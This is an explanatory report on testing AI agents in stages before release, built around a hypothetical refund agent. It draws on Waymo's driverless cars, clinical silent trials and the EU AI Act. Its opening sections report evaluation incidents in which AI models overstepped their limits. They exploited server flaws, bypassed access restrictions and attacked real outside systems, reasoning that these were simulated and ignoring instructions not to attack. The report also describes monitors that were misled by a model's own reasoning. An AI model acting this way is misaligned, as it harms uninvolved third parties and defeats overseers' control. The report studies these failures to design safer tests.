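Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in its own web-reading tool. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

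These cases are closer to the refund agent's work, because filling in forms and looking up records are ordinary office tasks. An agent that submits the wrong form on a supplier's website can cause trouble without any hacking skill.

### How the models treated signs that the internet was real

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents in its own tests mainly on the faulty set-up. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, so they arguably had good reason to think the real systems were simulated. In September it revised this view, and it now describes the models' reasoning as biased, meaning they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them carry on with the task.

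To test this, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool reply from the incident alone and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classed 79% of the replies as real. During the incident, the model had recognised only 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation and not addressed whether the rest were real. The comparison is a little unfair because the model had read that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason for doubt, and the copies had not.

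The results of a second experiment are harder to explain as an honest mistake. The researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the harmful software, and added signs that the network was real. The share of restarts in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of restarts. Stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing there, but in 22% of restarts it then looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

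Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real reduced the share of restarts in which the model acted against it only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced the share to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

Anthropic had found it somewhat encouraging in July that the internal research model stopped on its own. But when the researchers replayed up to ten actions from the moment it identified the company, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

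Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who are researchers at the institute, found a related problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on during its long task, each suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

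Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. A simulator supplied all the tool replies, so a model that called its surroundings artificial was right, and its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do online.

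The shop should therefore test what the agent does as well as what it says it would do. The refund agent might correctly say that it must wait for the customer's agreement, but then pay without that agreement in the middle of a long conversation.

### Does training in simulations explain it?

An agent trained entirely in simulations might learn to assume that it is always in one. Anthropic suggests that its own models may tend to assume this when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. Its investigation did not establish this as the cause and found no single root cause.

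In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution impossible.

Other results fit less well. In the affected family of tasks, the behaviour fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% during training, so training did not appear to reward it overall. Claude Opus 5 showed the behaviour at a rate of 0.21% late in its own training, yet it took severely harmful actions in only 31% of runs in a simulated version of the incidents, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. A belief that the environment was simulated also cannot explain all four incidents, because Opus 4.7 had identified the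 company as real and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated.

There is better evidence that the content of the simulations matters. Anthropic had built training tasks that were impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a half-finished Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. The model's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored 4.1.

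Training tasks that reward cheating can make a model more likely to cause harm. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on such tasks. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, it attacked the imitation Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. To guard against this, the refund agent's developers could include invented cases that no permitted action can solve, such as an order missing from the database, and reward the agent only if it escalates them.

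### Verifying the isolation

Anthropic concluded that it had relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now requires of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model itself, and the testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

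The shop can apply the same principle more simply. Before each laboratory test, it can try to reach the live payment system from the test environment and go ahead only if the attempt fails. It should also keep the live system's passwords where the agent can't read them.

Isolation reduces realism more than any other protection, because it turns the test into a simulation, with the gaps of any simulation. The AISI is therefore building finer network controls, which should allow useful connections without giving the agent access to the whole internet. It also now requires testers to justify internet access in each case.

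Testers have to confirm that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around the limits. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model had lost its intended target or failed to find the flag there before it turned to outsiders. Testers also have to state which systems and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a description such as "You do not have internet access" is false if somebody has left the connection open.

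Clear limits also make a test less realistic, since real users seldom spell them out. If the agent is forbidden to open other customers' orders during the test, testers can't learn whether it would have left them alone without being told. The shop can avoid this problem by giving the agent the same instructions in the test and after release.

### A gate on live actions

Instructions alone are a weak protection in a long task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic's researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A safer design enforces the limit in separate software that the agent can't change.

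The filter that Awadallah and colleagues used when collecting *Fara-1.5*'s training data on live websites is such a gate. Before the simulated user could answer a question from the agent, a language model compared the question with a list of forbidden effects:

- registering an account or logging in;
- paying, or completing a booking;
- sending messages or posting in public;
- changing a subscription or other real data;
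- giving out sensitive identifying information.

The simulated user could reply only to harmless questions about filters, sorting and preferences. Any other question ended the attempt. The software saved each decision with its reasons, so the researchers could check and adjust which questions counted as harmless.

This gate would not catch an agent that pressed the "buy" button without asking, so the researchers also forbade the agent to take irreversible steps. In a test of the refund agent, the gate needs to sit between the agent and the refund tool, so that every payment has to pass through it.

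The researchers discarded the halted attempts, which is reasonable when collecting training data but would distort a test score. Suppose the gate halts 40 of 100 refund cases because money would have moved, and the agent handles 57 of the other 60 correctly. A score of 95% would leave out every case that involved a payment. The shop should save each payment the agent proposed and have staff judge whether it was right, although this still can't show how the payment system or the customer would have responded.

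### Limits on access and spending

Several simpler limits leave the agent in contact with the real shop. Each one removes something from the test:

| Protection | In the refund test | What the test can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can look up live orders but can't change them | Whether its refunds go through, and what it does after a payment fails |
| Test accounts | Staff buy goods with the shop's own cards and then claim refunds | What real customers ask for and how they write |
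| Approval of irreversible actions | A member of staff confirms each refund before the money moves | How the agent's mistakes play out when nobody checks, and how customers respond to an instant refund |
| Spending limit | The payment system refuses refunds above $50, or $500 in a day | How the agent handles larger claims, and anything that happens after the limit is reached |

Each limit has to match the failure it is meant to prevent. A limit of $50 per refund would not prevent two payments of $40 for the same kettle, so the payment system also needs a limit for each item. No spending limit protects customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses, so the shop also needs staff to review refusals within a day or so, while it can still correct the mistake.

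Test accounts deserve more use than their place in the table suggests. They let the shop try a refund that times out after the money has moved, using the real payment system but risking only its own money. They can't provide a representative sample of customers, but the shop doesn't need one to find faults in the live software.

### Monitoring and stopping

The protections above work only against dangers that somebody anticipated. Monitoring is meant to catch the rest. After the 2026 incidents, reviewing transcripts helped Anthropic understand what had happened, but the review came months later, too late to stop the intrusions. Its new monitor examines each action before it takes effect. If the model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

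Anthropic replayed three of the incidents to see which of its monitors would have worked. The new monitor caught them reliably, but Anthropic built it after the incidents, so the test favoured it. An older monitor, which checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal hacking exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow.

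A monitor that read transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and the replies, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, the reasoning helped the monitor, which caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused. A careful tester would therefore run the monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning.

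Silent monitoring keeps the test realistic unless the agent can detect it. Blocking an action makes the test less realistic, because the agent sees the refusal and may change course. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action. The shop should count a blocked payment as a failure at the point of the block, whatever the agent does next.

Somebody also has to be able to stop the test. The most reliable way to stop the refund agent is to cancel its access to the payment system, which works even if the agent ignores instructions. Staff should practise this, check for refunds already queued, and take over any interrupted conversations.

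The agent also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up after it accidentally made its target unreachable, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime broke into an outsider's machine. When Anthropic's researchers gave the internal research model a working way to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. The refund agent's escalation tool already gives it such an exit, so the shop only has to make sure a member of staff answers during the test.

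### Consent and the EU's rules

Customers can agree to take part in a live test. The shop could tell them that an unreleased agent will handle their claim and let them choose a member of staff instead. This protects their right to choose, but the people who accept may have simpler claims or more patience than those who refuse. The shop can check whether the two groups' claims differ by comparing them, but this won't measure patience.

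For some AI systems, the European Union makes consent a legal condition. The EU's AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk and lists many of them in its Annex III, including systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 60 allows a developer to test such a system in real-world conditions before release, outside the official supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. The main conditions are these:

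- The developer submits a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has to approve it. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the approval is automatic unless national law rules this out.
- The developer registers the test.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The developer can extend it once, by up to six more months, after notifying the authority and explaining why.
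- Qualified people oversee the test, and vulnerable participants receive suitable protection.
- People can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Article 61 requires the developer to get participants' consent before the test, after clearly explaining its purpose, its expected duration, any inconvenience and their rights, including how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The developer must date and document the consent and give participants a copy. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask for their personal data to be deleted. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

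The developer must report any serious incident and must either reduce the danger at once or suspend or end the test. It is also liable under existing law for any damage.

Under the Act's original timetable, Articles 60 and 61 apply from August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Those requirements are in a different chapter from the testing rules in Articles 60 and 61, so the testing rules appear to apply already. Some doubt remains because the postponed chapter also contains the article that defines which systems are high-risk.

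An agent that handles kettle refunds is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the shop could run its test without this approval. The conditions are still a useful guide, especially the one on reversibility. Staff can reopen a claim that the agent wrongly refused, but they can't take back a message that revealed one customer's address to another.

The consent rules protect people who take part in a test. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was not a participant, and the testers could not have asked for consent in advance because they did not know whom the agent would approach. Protection for such people has to come from limits on what the agent can reach.

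## What do driverless cars and clinical software show about testing in stages?

Driverless cars and medical software can injure people, so their developers normally test them in several safer stages before they affect the public. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has described its stages in detail and publishes its crash record. In medicine, IBM's Watson for Oncology was reportedly trained on invented patient cases and still reached hospitals. Some hospitals now use silent trials to catch such problems before software affects anyone's care.

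### From simulated roads to public ones

By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions more in simulation, according to Waymo (2026). Some simulations start from a recorded drive. Engineers can change the car's route, the weather, the traffic lights or what other road users do, and check, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

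A simulation made only from recorded images breaks down when the car leaves its original route, because no camera captured the new view. Waymo fills the gaps with its World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can generate situations Waymo's cars have never encountered. The World Model can create a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road from a short text description. It generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

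Someone still has to think of a rare event, such as meeting an elephant, before it can be simulated, and a generated elephant may move in ways that a real one wouldn't. Waymo's announcement includes no measurement of how well the car's behaviour in generated scenes predicts its behaviour on the road. Tests on closed tracks provide a partial check. Waymo (2020) described repeating scenarios on a track after its cars had completed them in simulation, which can expose errors in the simulator. Before it opened freeways to the public, the company also staged dangers such as an overturned car and a motorcyclist riding between lanes. GovTech reports that engineers can then rerun such events in simulation and vary the details.

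The later stages took place on real freeways:

| Stage | Who was in the car | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving | A trained specialist | Drove millions of miles in cars and trucks by January 2024 |
| Driverless trips for staff | Employees, and later their guests | Started in Phoenix in 2024, then added San Francisco and Los Angeles |
| Public service | Paying riders | Started in the same three areas in November 2025, with a limited but growing number of riders |

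Waymo announced driverless freeway testing with employees in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). It opened the service to the public 22 months later, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). The employee stage can be much shorter in new cities. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on July 8 that driverless trips for employees would soon begin in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas. The first three had public service by September 1, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026).

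One likely reason for the difference is that a car in a new city mostly does a kind of driving for which Waymo already has evidence. Freeway driving was new, and it also provides less evidence per mile because critical events are rarer there, as a Waymo engineer explains in CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025). When Waymo introduces a new vehicle, it puts the specialist back in the car, as it did in July with the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

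### How Waymo decides that it is ready

Waymo's standard for release is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, who all work at Waymo, divide this into twelve criteria. These six are the most relevant to other kinds of agent:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the car responds when another road user creates a danger, compared with a benchmark such as a sober, attentive human driver |
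| Predicted collisions | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human rate |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of test scenarios, and how often the car breaks important rules |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops wrongly, delays others or gets stranded |
| High severity | How well the tests cover situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
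| Field safety | Whether Waymo can detect new dangers after release and suspend the service |

The predicted collision rate combines real and simulated events. If a car nearly crashed during testing, for instance, engineers can simulate what would have happened if someone had reacted differently.

Testers can use the high-severity criterion to estimate how incomplete a list of edge cases is. If the refund shop finds 12 new kinds of problem in its first 1,000 test conversations and 11 more in the next 1,000, its list is probably far from complete. If it finds only one in the second 1,000, it has more reason to trust the list, although a very rare problem could still be missing.

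Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation. The specialist responsible for each method reports the results to a committee of senior managers. The committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The company weighs the twelve results together because, Favarò and colleagues argue, nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number. A single event can still block a release, and this has happened.

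The board also decides how to release the new version. It can limit the total number of miles, divide them between cities, exclude conditions such as dense fog and introduce the software to the fleet gradually. A limit on miles restricts how many people can be harmed if the predicted crash rate is wrong.

Waymo hasn't published the numerical targets in this account, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are or how narrowly a version passed. An outside organisation has audited the company's safety case programme (CleanTechnica, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Such an audit can check whether Waymo's process is sound, but it can't guarantee that every version the process approves will be safe.

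### How many miles would prove a car safe?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

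This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%, and to show that they were better than human drivers if their true rate was 20% lower:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
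| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The formula is

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where n is the number of miles, λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ₁ is the car's true rate. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so a small improvement is extremely hard to prove. If the cars were only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion miles.

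When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's driverless fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations that could change as evidence accumulated.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Google's project became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes, compared with the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58. The counts include crashes that somebody else caused.

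Most of the uncertainty is in the human benchmark. Human drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 75%. Waymo also gave more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It did not adjust for time of day.

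An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general conclusion. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Waymo's injury figures.

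This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. It does not yet show whether they cause fewer deaths, and Waymo says it has too few miles to tell. The total is just below the 275 million miles needed under RAND's calculation even if there had been no deaths. If the true death rate were 80% below the RAND benchmark, the cars would need about 580 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was lower by any amount.

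Waymo also collected most of this evidence by operating a public service, so its record doesn't refute the RAND conclusion about testing before release. The miles come from many versions of the software, so only some were driven with the newest one. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo says its own mileage is still limited.

### The freeway pause of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, a year after Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In a separate incident, a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). Waymo says no collisions or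 injuries resulted (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

The department called the cars an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly driven into areas with workers and equipment. It had already restricted them after similar incidents on May 18, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but the problem came back. Waymo responded to the November order by pausing freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued, and so did freeway testing with specialists aboard (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*), so freeway driving had in effect gone back to the supervised stage.

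Like the refund agent's rare double payments, a failure on the road can be missed in the earlier stages and appear in public service just because the cars drive many more miles there. The incidents on Route 101 also show why a fleet's failures are not independent. Three human drivers would probably not all misread the same closure, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake. A refund agent that serves hundreds of customers at once can likewise repeat one mistake with many of them. Three failures may therefore come from one fault, and a fix for one layout of cones and signs may not work for the next.

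The crash rate would not have revealed the problem, because a car can drive through a work zone without hitting anyone. Waymo's criteria include obeying the rules of the road, which should cover such behaviour. Public accounts don't show whether Waymo had never tested closures like this one, or whether the cars had passed such tests in simulation and then failed on the road. Waymo would need more varied tests in the first case and a better simulator in the second.

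The earlier stages still gave Waymo a slower service to return to, and limiting freeway rides to some areas meant fewer cars were exposed to the fault. But passing the staff stage did not prove that the cars could handle every closure, and the recurrence after May shows that a repair needs its own test on situations its developers haven't seen.

### Watson for Oncology and its invented patients

Watson for Oncology read a cancer patient's details and sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid, but doctors still chose the treatment. IBM developed the system with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and hospitals in several countries adopted it.

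In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents from the previous year. According to the documents, IBM's cancer software was trained mainly on synthetic cases, or patients invented by doctors. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and the recommended treatments reflected the views of a few specialists for each cancer. The documents also described unsafe and incorrect advice, such as giving a drug that can cause fatal bleeding to a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this advice came from a test and did not involve a real patient.

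The reporting is good evidence that IBM staff knew of dangerous recommendations while hospitals were using the product. It does not show that the advice harmed anyone, or that the invented cases caused the errors. Real cases from one hospital could have taught the software the same narrow preferences.

Other researchers tested Watson on real cases by comparing its advice with doctors' decisions. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found agreement in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. At a South Korean hospital, Lee and colleagues (2018) found agreement in 49% of 656 colon cancer cases. Part of this difference comes from how the studies defined agreement. The Indian figure includes treatments that Watson listed only as worth considering, and including those raises the Korean figure to about 66%. The cancers and local practice also differed.

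Agreement with doctors is also weak evidence of good advice. The software and the doctor might both be wrong, or they might disagree because the software's recommendation was better. Neither study measured whether patients who received the recommended treatments lived longer. A refund test has the same problem if it only compares the agent's decisions with the staff's.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, medical software makes predictions from real patients' data as it arrives, but the doctors treating those patients don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. The patients' care doesn't change, so a wrong prediction does no harm. The equivalent for a software agent is a shadow test.

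*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes software that examined ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicted whether a blockage was the cause. The researchers measured its accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with a blockage than to a randomly chosen infant without one. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The software's AUC was 0.90 during development and 0.50 in its first silent trial.

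The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney had the blockage, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the software scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data. Doctors relying on the first version would have received advice no better than chance, and a test on old records from the same source would probably have missed the problem because those images had the old format.

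Many silent trials are less thorough. A review by Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found 75 suitable studies published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported the AUC or similar measures, but far fewer checked the predictions against a reliable clinical verdict, and few examined how doctors would use the software.

Treatment can also distort the comparison. Suppose the software correctly predicts that a patient will develop a dangerous infection, and a doctor who hasn't seen the prediction gives antibiotics for other reasons. The infection never develops, so the correct warning counts as a false alarm. The trial also can't show whether doctors would have trusted the warning. To find out whether software improves care, researchers have to compare patients whose treatment it influenced with patients treated without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

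### What carries over to software agents

Cars, clinical software and the refund agent differ in ways that affect how useful each stage is:

| | Waymo's cars | Clinical software | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | New releases, each with a formal review | Developers can keep one version for a whole trial | Staff can change its instructions in minutes, and a supplier can replace its model |
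| Limits of the task | Chosen cities, mapped roads and permitted weather | Often one condition and a fixed set of inputs | Three tools, but customers can write anything |
| Exposure | Miles | Patients | Refund requests, which vary greatly in difficulty |
| Who bears the harm | Passengers and other road users | Patients, usually with a doctor checking the advice | Customers who don't get a valid refund, and the shop when it overpays |

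Frequent changes to the agent weaken the evidence most. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and changes the agent every week, each version handles about 2,300. Even if a version had no failures, the shop could rule out only a failure rate above about 0.13%. Waymo pools data from many software versions to get enough miles, which is reasonable for judging the whole service but can hide a fault in the latest release. The shop should therefore change the agent less often during a trial and rerun its most important tests after each change.

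Waymo can also limit the conditions its cars encounter, and its published record comes from pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) notes. The shop can't control what customers write, but it can control what the agent is allowed to do. Much like keeping a car off the freeway, capping refund amounts prevents the agent from acting in cases where the shop has little evidence.

The shop has one advantage in measuring exposure, because its software can record every request and action, but it usually lacks a human benchmark. Waymo can compare its cars with police records of millions of human drivers. Most shops don't know how often their staff pay a claim twice or refuse a valid one, so they would have to check a sample of past cases before they could say whether the agent was better or worse.

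The harm from a refund error is usually smaller and easier to reverse than the harm from a car crash, so the shop can reasonably move through the stages faster than Waymo. But a software agent that can publish code or send private records may harm people who never dealt with its developer, as the hacking tests of 2026 showed, so it should be compared with a car on a public road.

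## How should the stages of testing be arranged before release?

Tests should run from least to most potentially harmful. The shop can start where a mistake affects nobody, then make one more thing real at each stage: first its software, then its customers' problems, then their replies to the agent, and finally the money. A bad agent will then usually fail before it can do much harm.

### Defining the job first

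Before testing, the shop has to write down what the agent is for. Suppose it handles refund claims of up to $100, in English, by chat, with its three current tools, and staff handle everything else. This description determines which cases are representative. If the shop later wants to serve customers in Spanish, its earlier results won't cover them.

The shop can then define a serious error. For the refund agent, it might be any of these:

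- moving money without the customer's agreement, twice, or to the wrong account;
- refusing a valid claim;
- telling a customer about a refund that it hasn't made;
- revealing one customer's details to another.

Minor errors, such as clumsy messages and needless escalations, need their own limit, because an agent that escalated every case to staff would never make a serious error. The shop might require the agent to resolve at least 70% of the cases it is meant to handle.

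If the agent keeps failing on one kind of case, the shop can narrow the job, for example by sending every gift-card order to staff. Ordinary software should sort the orders using the payment record. The shop then has to test the narrower job on new cases, because deleting every kind of case the agent failed on would always make the remaining results look clean.

### A plan in six stages

The numbers in this plan are illustrative, and a shop would set its own according to the harm an error could do.

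| Stage | Who could be harmed | The agent advances if | It goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic tasks | Nobody | It handles at least 90% of 500 invented cases correctly, including consent | It scores below 90% |
| Altered replicas with faults | Nobody, if the replica is sealed off | It never pays twice in 300 varied timeouts | It pays twice, or invents missing order details |
| Replay of past cases | Customers whose private records leak | Staff accept 95% of its next steps in 1,000 cases, with no serious error | It makes a serious error, or often meets a kind of request that its training lacked |
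| Shadow test on incoming cases | Customers whose private records leak | It makes no serious error in 3,000 cases | It makes one |
| Live use with approval of each refund | Customers who receive a wrong refusal or message, and anyone affected by an error that staff miss | It makes no serious error in 3,000 cases, counting those that staff block | It makes one |
| Small release with money limits | Customers and the shop, within the limits | It makes no serious error in about 3,150 requests | It makes one |

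The agent's 92% on held-out tasks came from a grader that did not check for consent, so the shop must first regrade those 500 conversations. If the agent paid without agreement in 5 of its 460 successes, its score falls to 91% and it still advances. Passing only means that the agent is worth testing further, because an error that runs throughout the synthetic world would also be in the test. The simulated customers should respond to what the agent writes instead of following a fixed script. Zhou Yu recommends simulations like this, with varied personalities, goals and rare cases, in InfoQ's *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*.

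The altered replicas show whether the agent has learned its task or only patterns specific to one artificial shop. Testers rename tools, delay replies, leave items out of orders and let refunds time out after the money has moved. If the agent handles 300 of these timeouts without paying twice, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on how often it pays twice after one. If the shop's logs show such a timeout in 1 of every 500 refunds, the fault should lead to double payment in fewer than 1 in 50,000 refunds. Showing this with ordinary refunds would take 150,000 of them. The test can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, or timeouts that work differently in the real payment system.

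Replaying recorded conversations adds real customers' problems and wording. Staff judge the agent's next step alongside the original employee's without knowing which is which, so that they don't favour their colleagues. The recorded customers can't react to the agent, though, and they may have had different problems from today's customers.

### The shadow test

In a shadow test, staff serve customers as usual while the agent works on the same requests out of sight. Each time a customer writes, the agent receives the conversation so far and proposes a message or an action. The software logs the proposal, and the employee's real reply becomes part of the conversation the agent sees next. The agent can look up orders on the live system because lookups change nothing, but the software logs proposed refunds without issuing them.

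These cases arrive after training has ended, so they can't have leaked into the training data. They also include things that old records lack, such as this week's faulty batch of kettles or today's delays in the order system. The agent should have read-only access, so that a fault in the test software can't turn a proposal into a payment. As in silent trials of medical software, staff shouldn't see the proposals before making their own decisions. Otherwise they might copy one of the agent's mistakes, and the test would count it as agreement.

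A shadow test can also supply the human benchmark that most shops lack. Graders can check the employees' decisions on the same cases as the agent's proposals. If employees make a serious error in one case in 400, the shop can compare the agent's error rate with that.

In a shadow test, an employee leads the conversation, so the agent never has to recover from its own bad question. It also can't pay anyone twice, because no money moves. Passing a shadow test therefore justifies only a supervised trial with customers.

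### Live use with approval

The agent now talks to customers itself, and the payment system carries out a refund only after an employee approves it. This stage is the first to test how customers respond to the agent and how the agent deals with the real payment system. The shop needs the protections for live tests already described, including a limit for each item, a daily review of refusals and a reliable way to stop.

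Approving refunds doesn't prevent leaks of private details, so software should also hold back any message that contains another customer's name or address. The test still can't show how customers respond to an instant refund, or what happens when nobody blocks an error.

### The small release

At this stage the payment system accepts refunds of up to $50 without approval for a random 5% of requests, or about 17 a day. After two weeks without a serious error, the share rises to 25%. Five weeks later the agent has handled about 3,150 requests in total. Staff still read the finished conversations because a wrong refusal, unlike a double payment, may not show up in the accounts. Claims between $50 and $100 still need approval until the shop has tested the higher limit separately.

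Rollback means returning quickly to the previous arrangement. The shop keeps the last approved version of the agent and its instructions, and it can cancel the agent's access to payments immediately. It also needs enough staff to take over the agent's conversations. It can't roll back if it has already cut its staff by a quarter because the agent handles a quarter of the requests.

After a serious error, the agent loses the relevant permission, so that, for example, every refund needs approval again. The developers repair the fault and restart testing at the earliest stage that could have exposed it. If the agent paid twice after a timeout, they restart with the altered replica, which probably handled the timeout differently from the real payment system. Restarting with live use would be quicker, but the replica would still be wrong when they tested the next version.

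### One gate worked through

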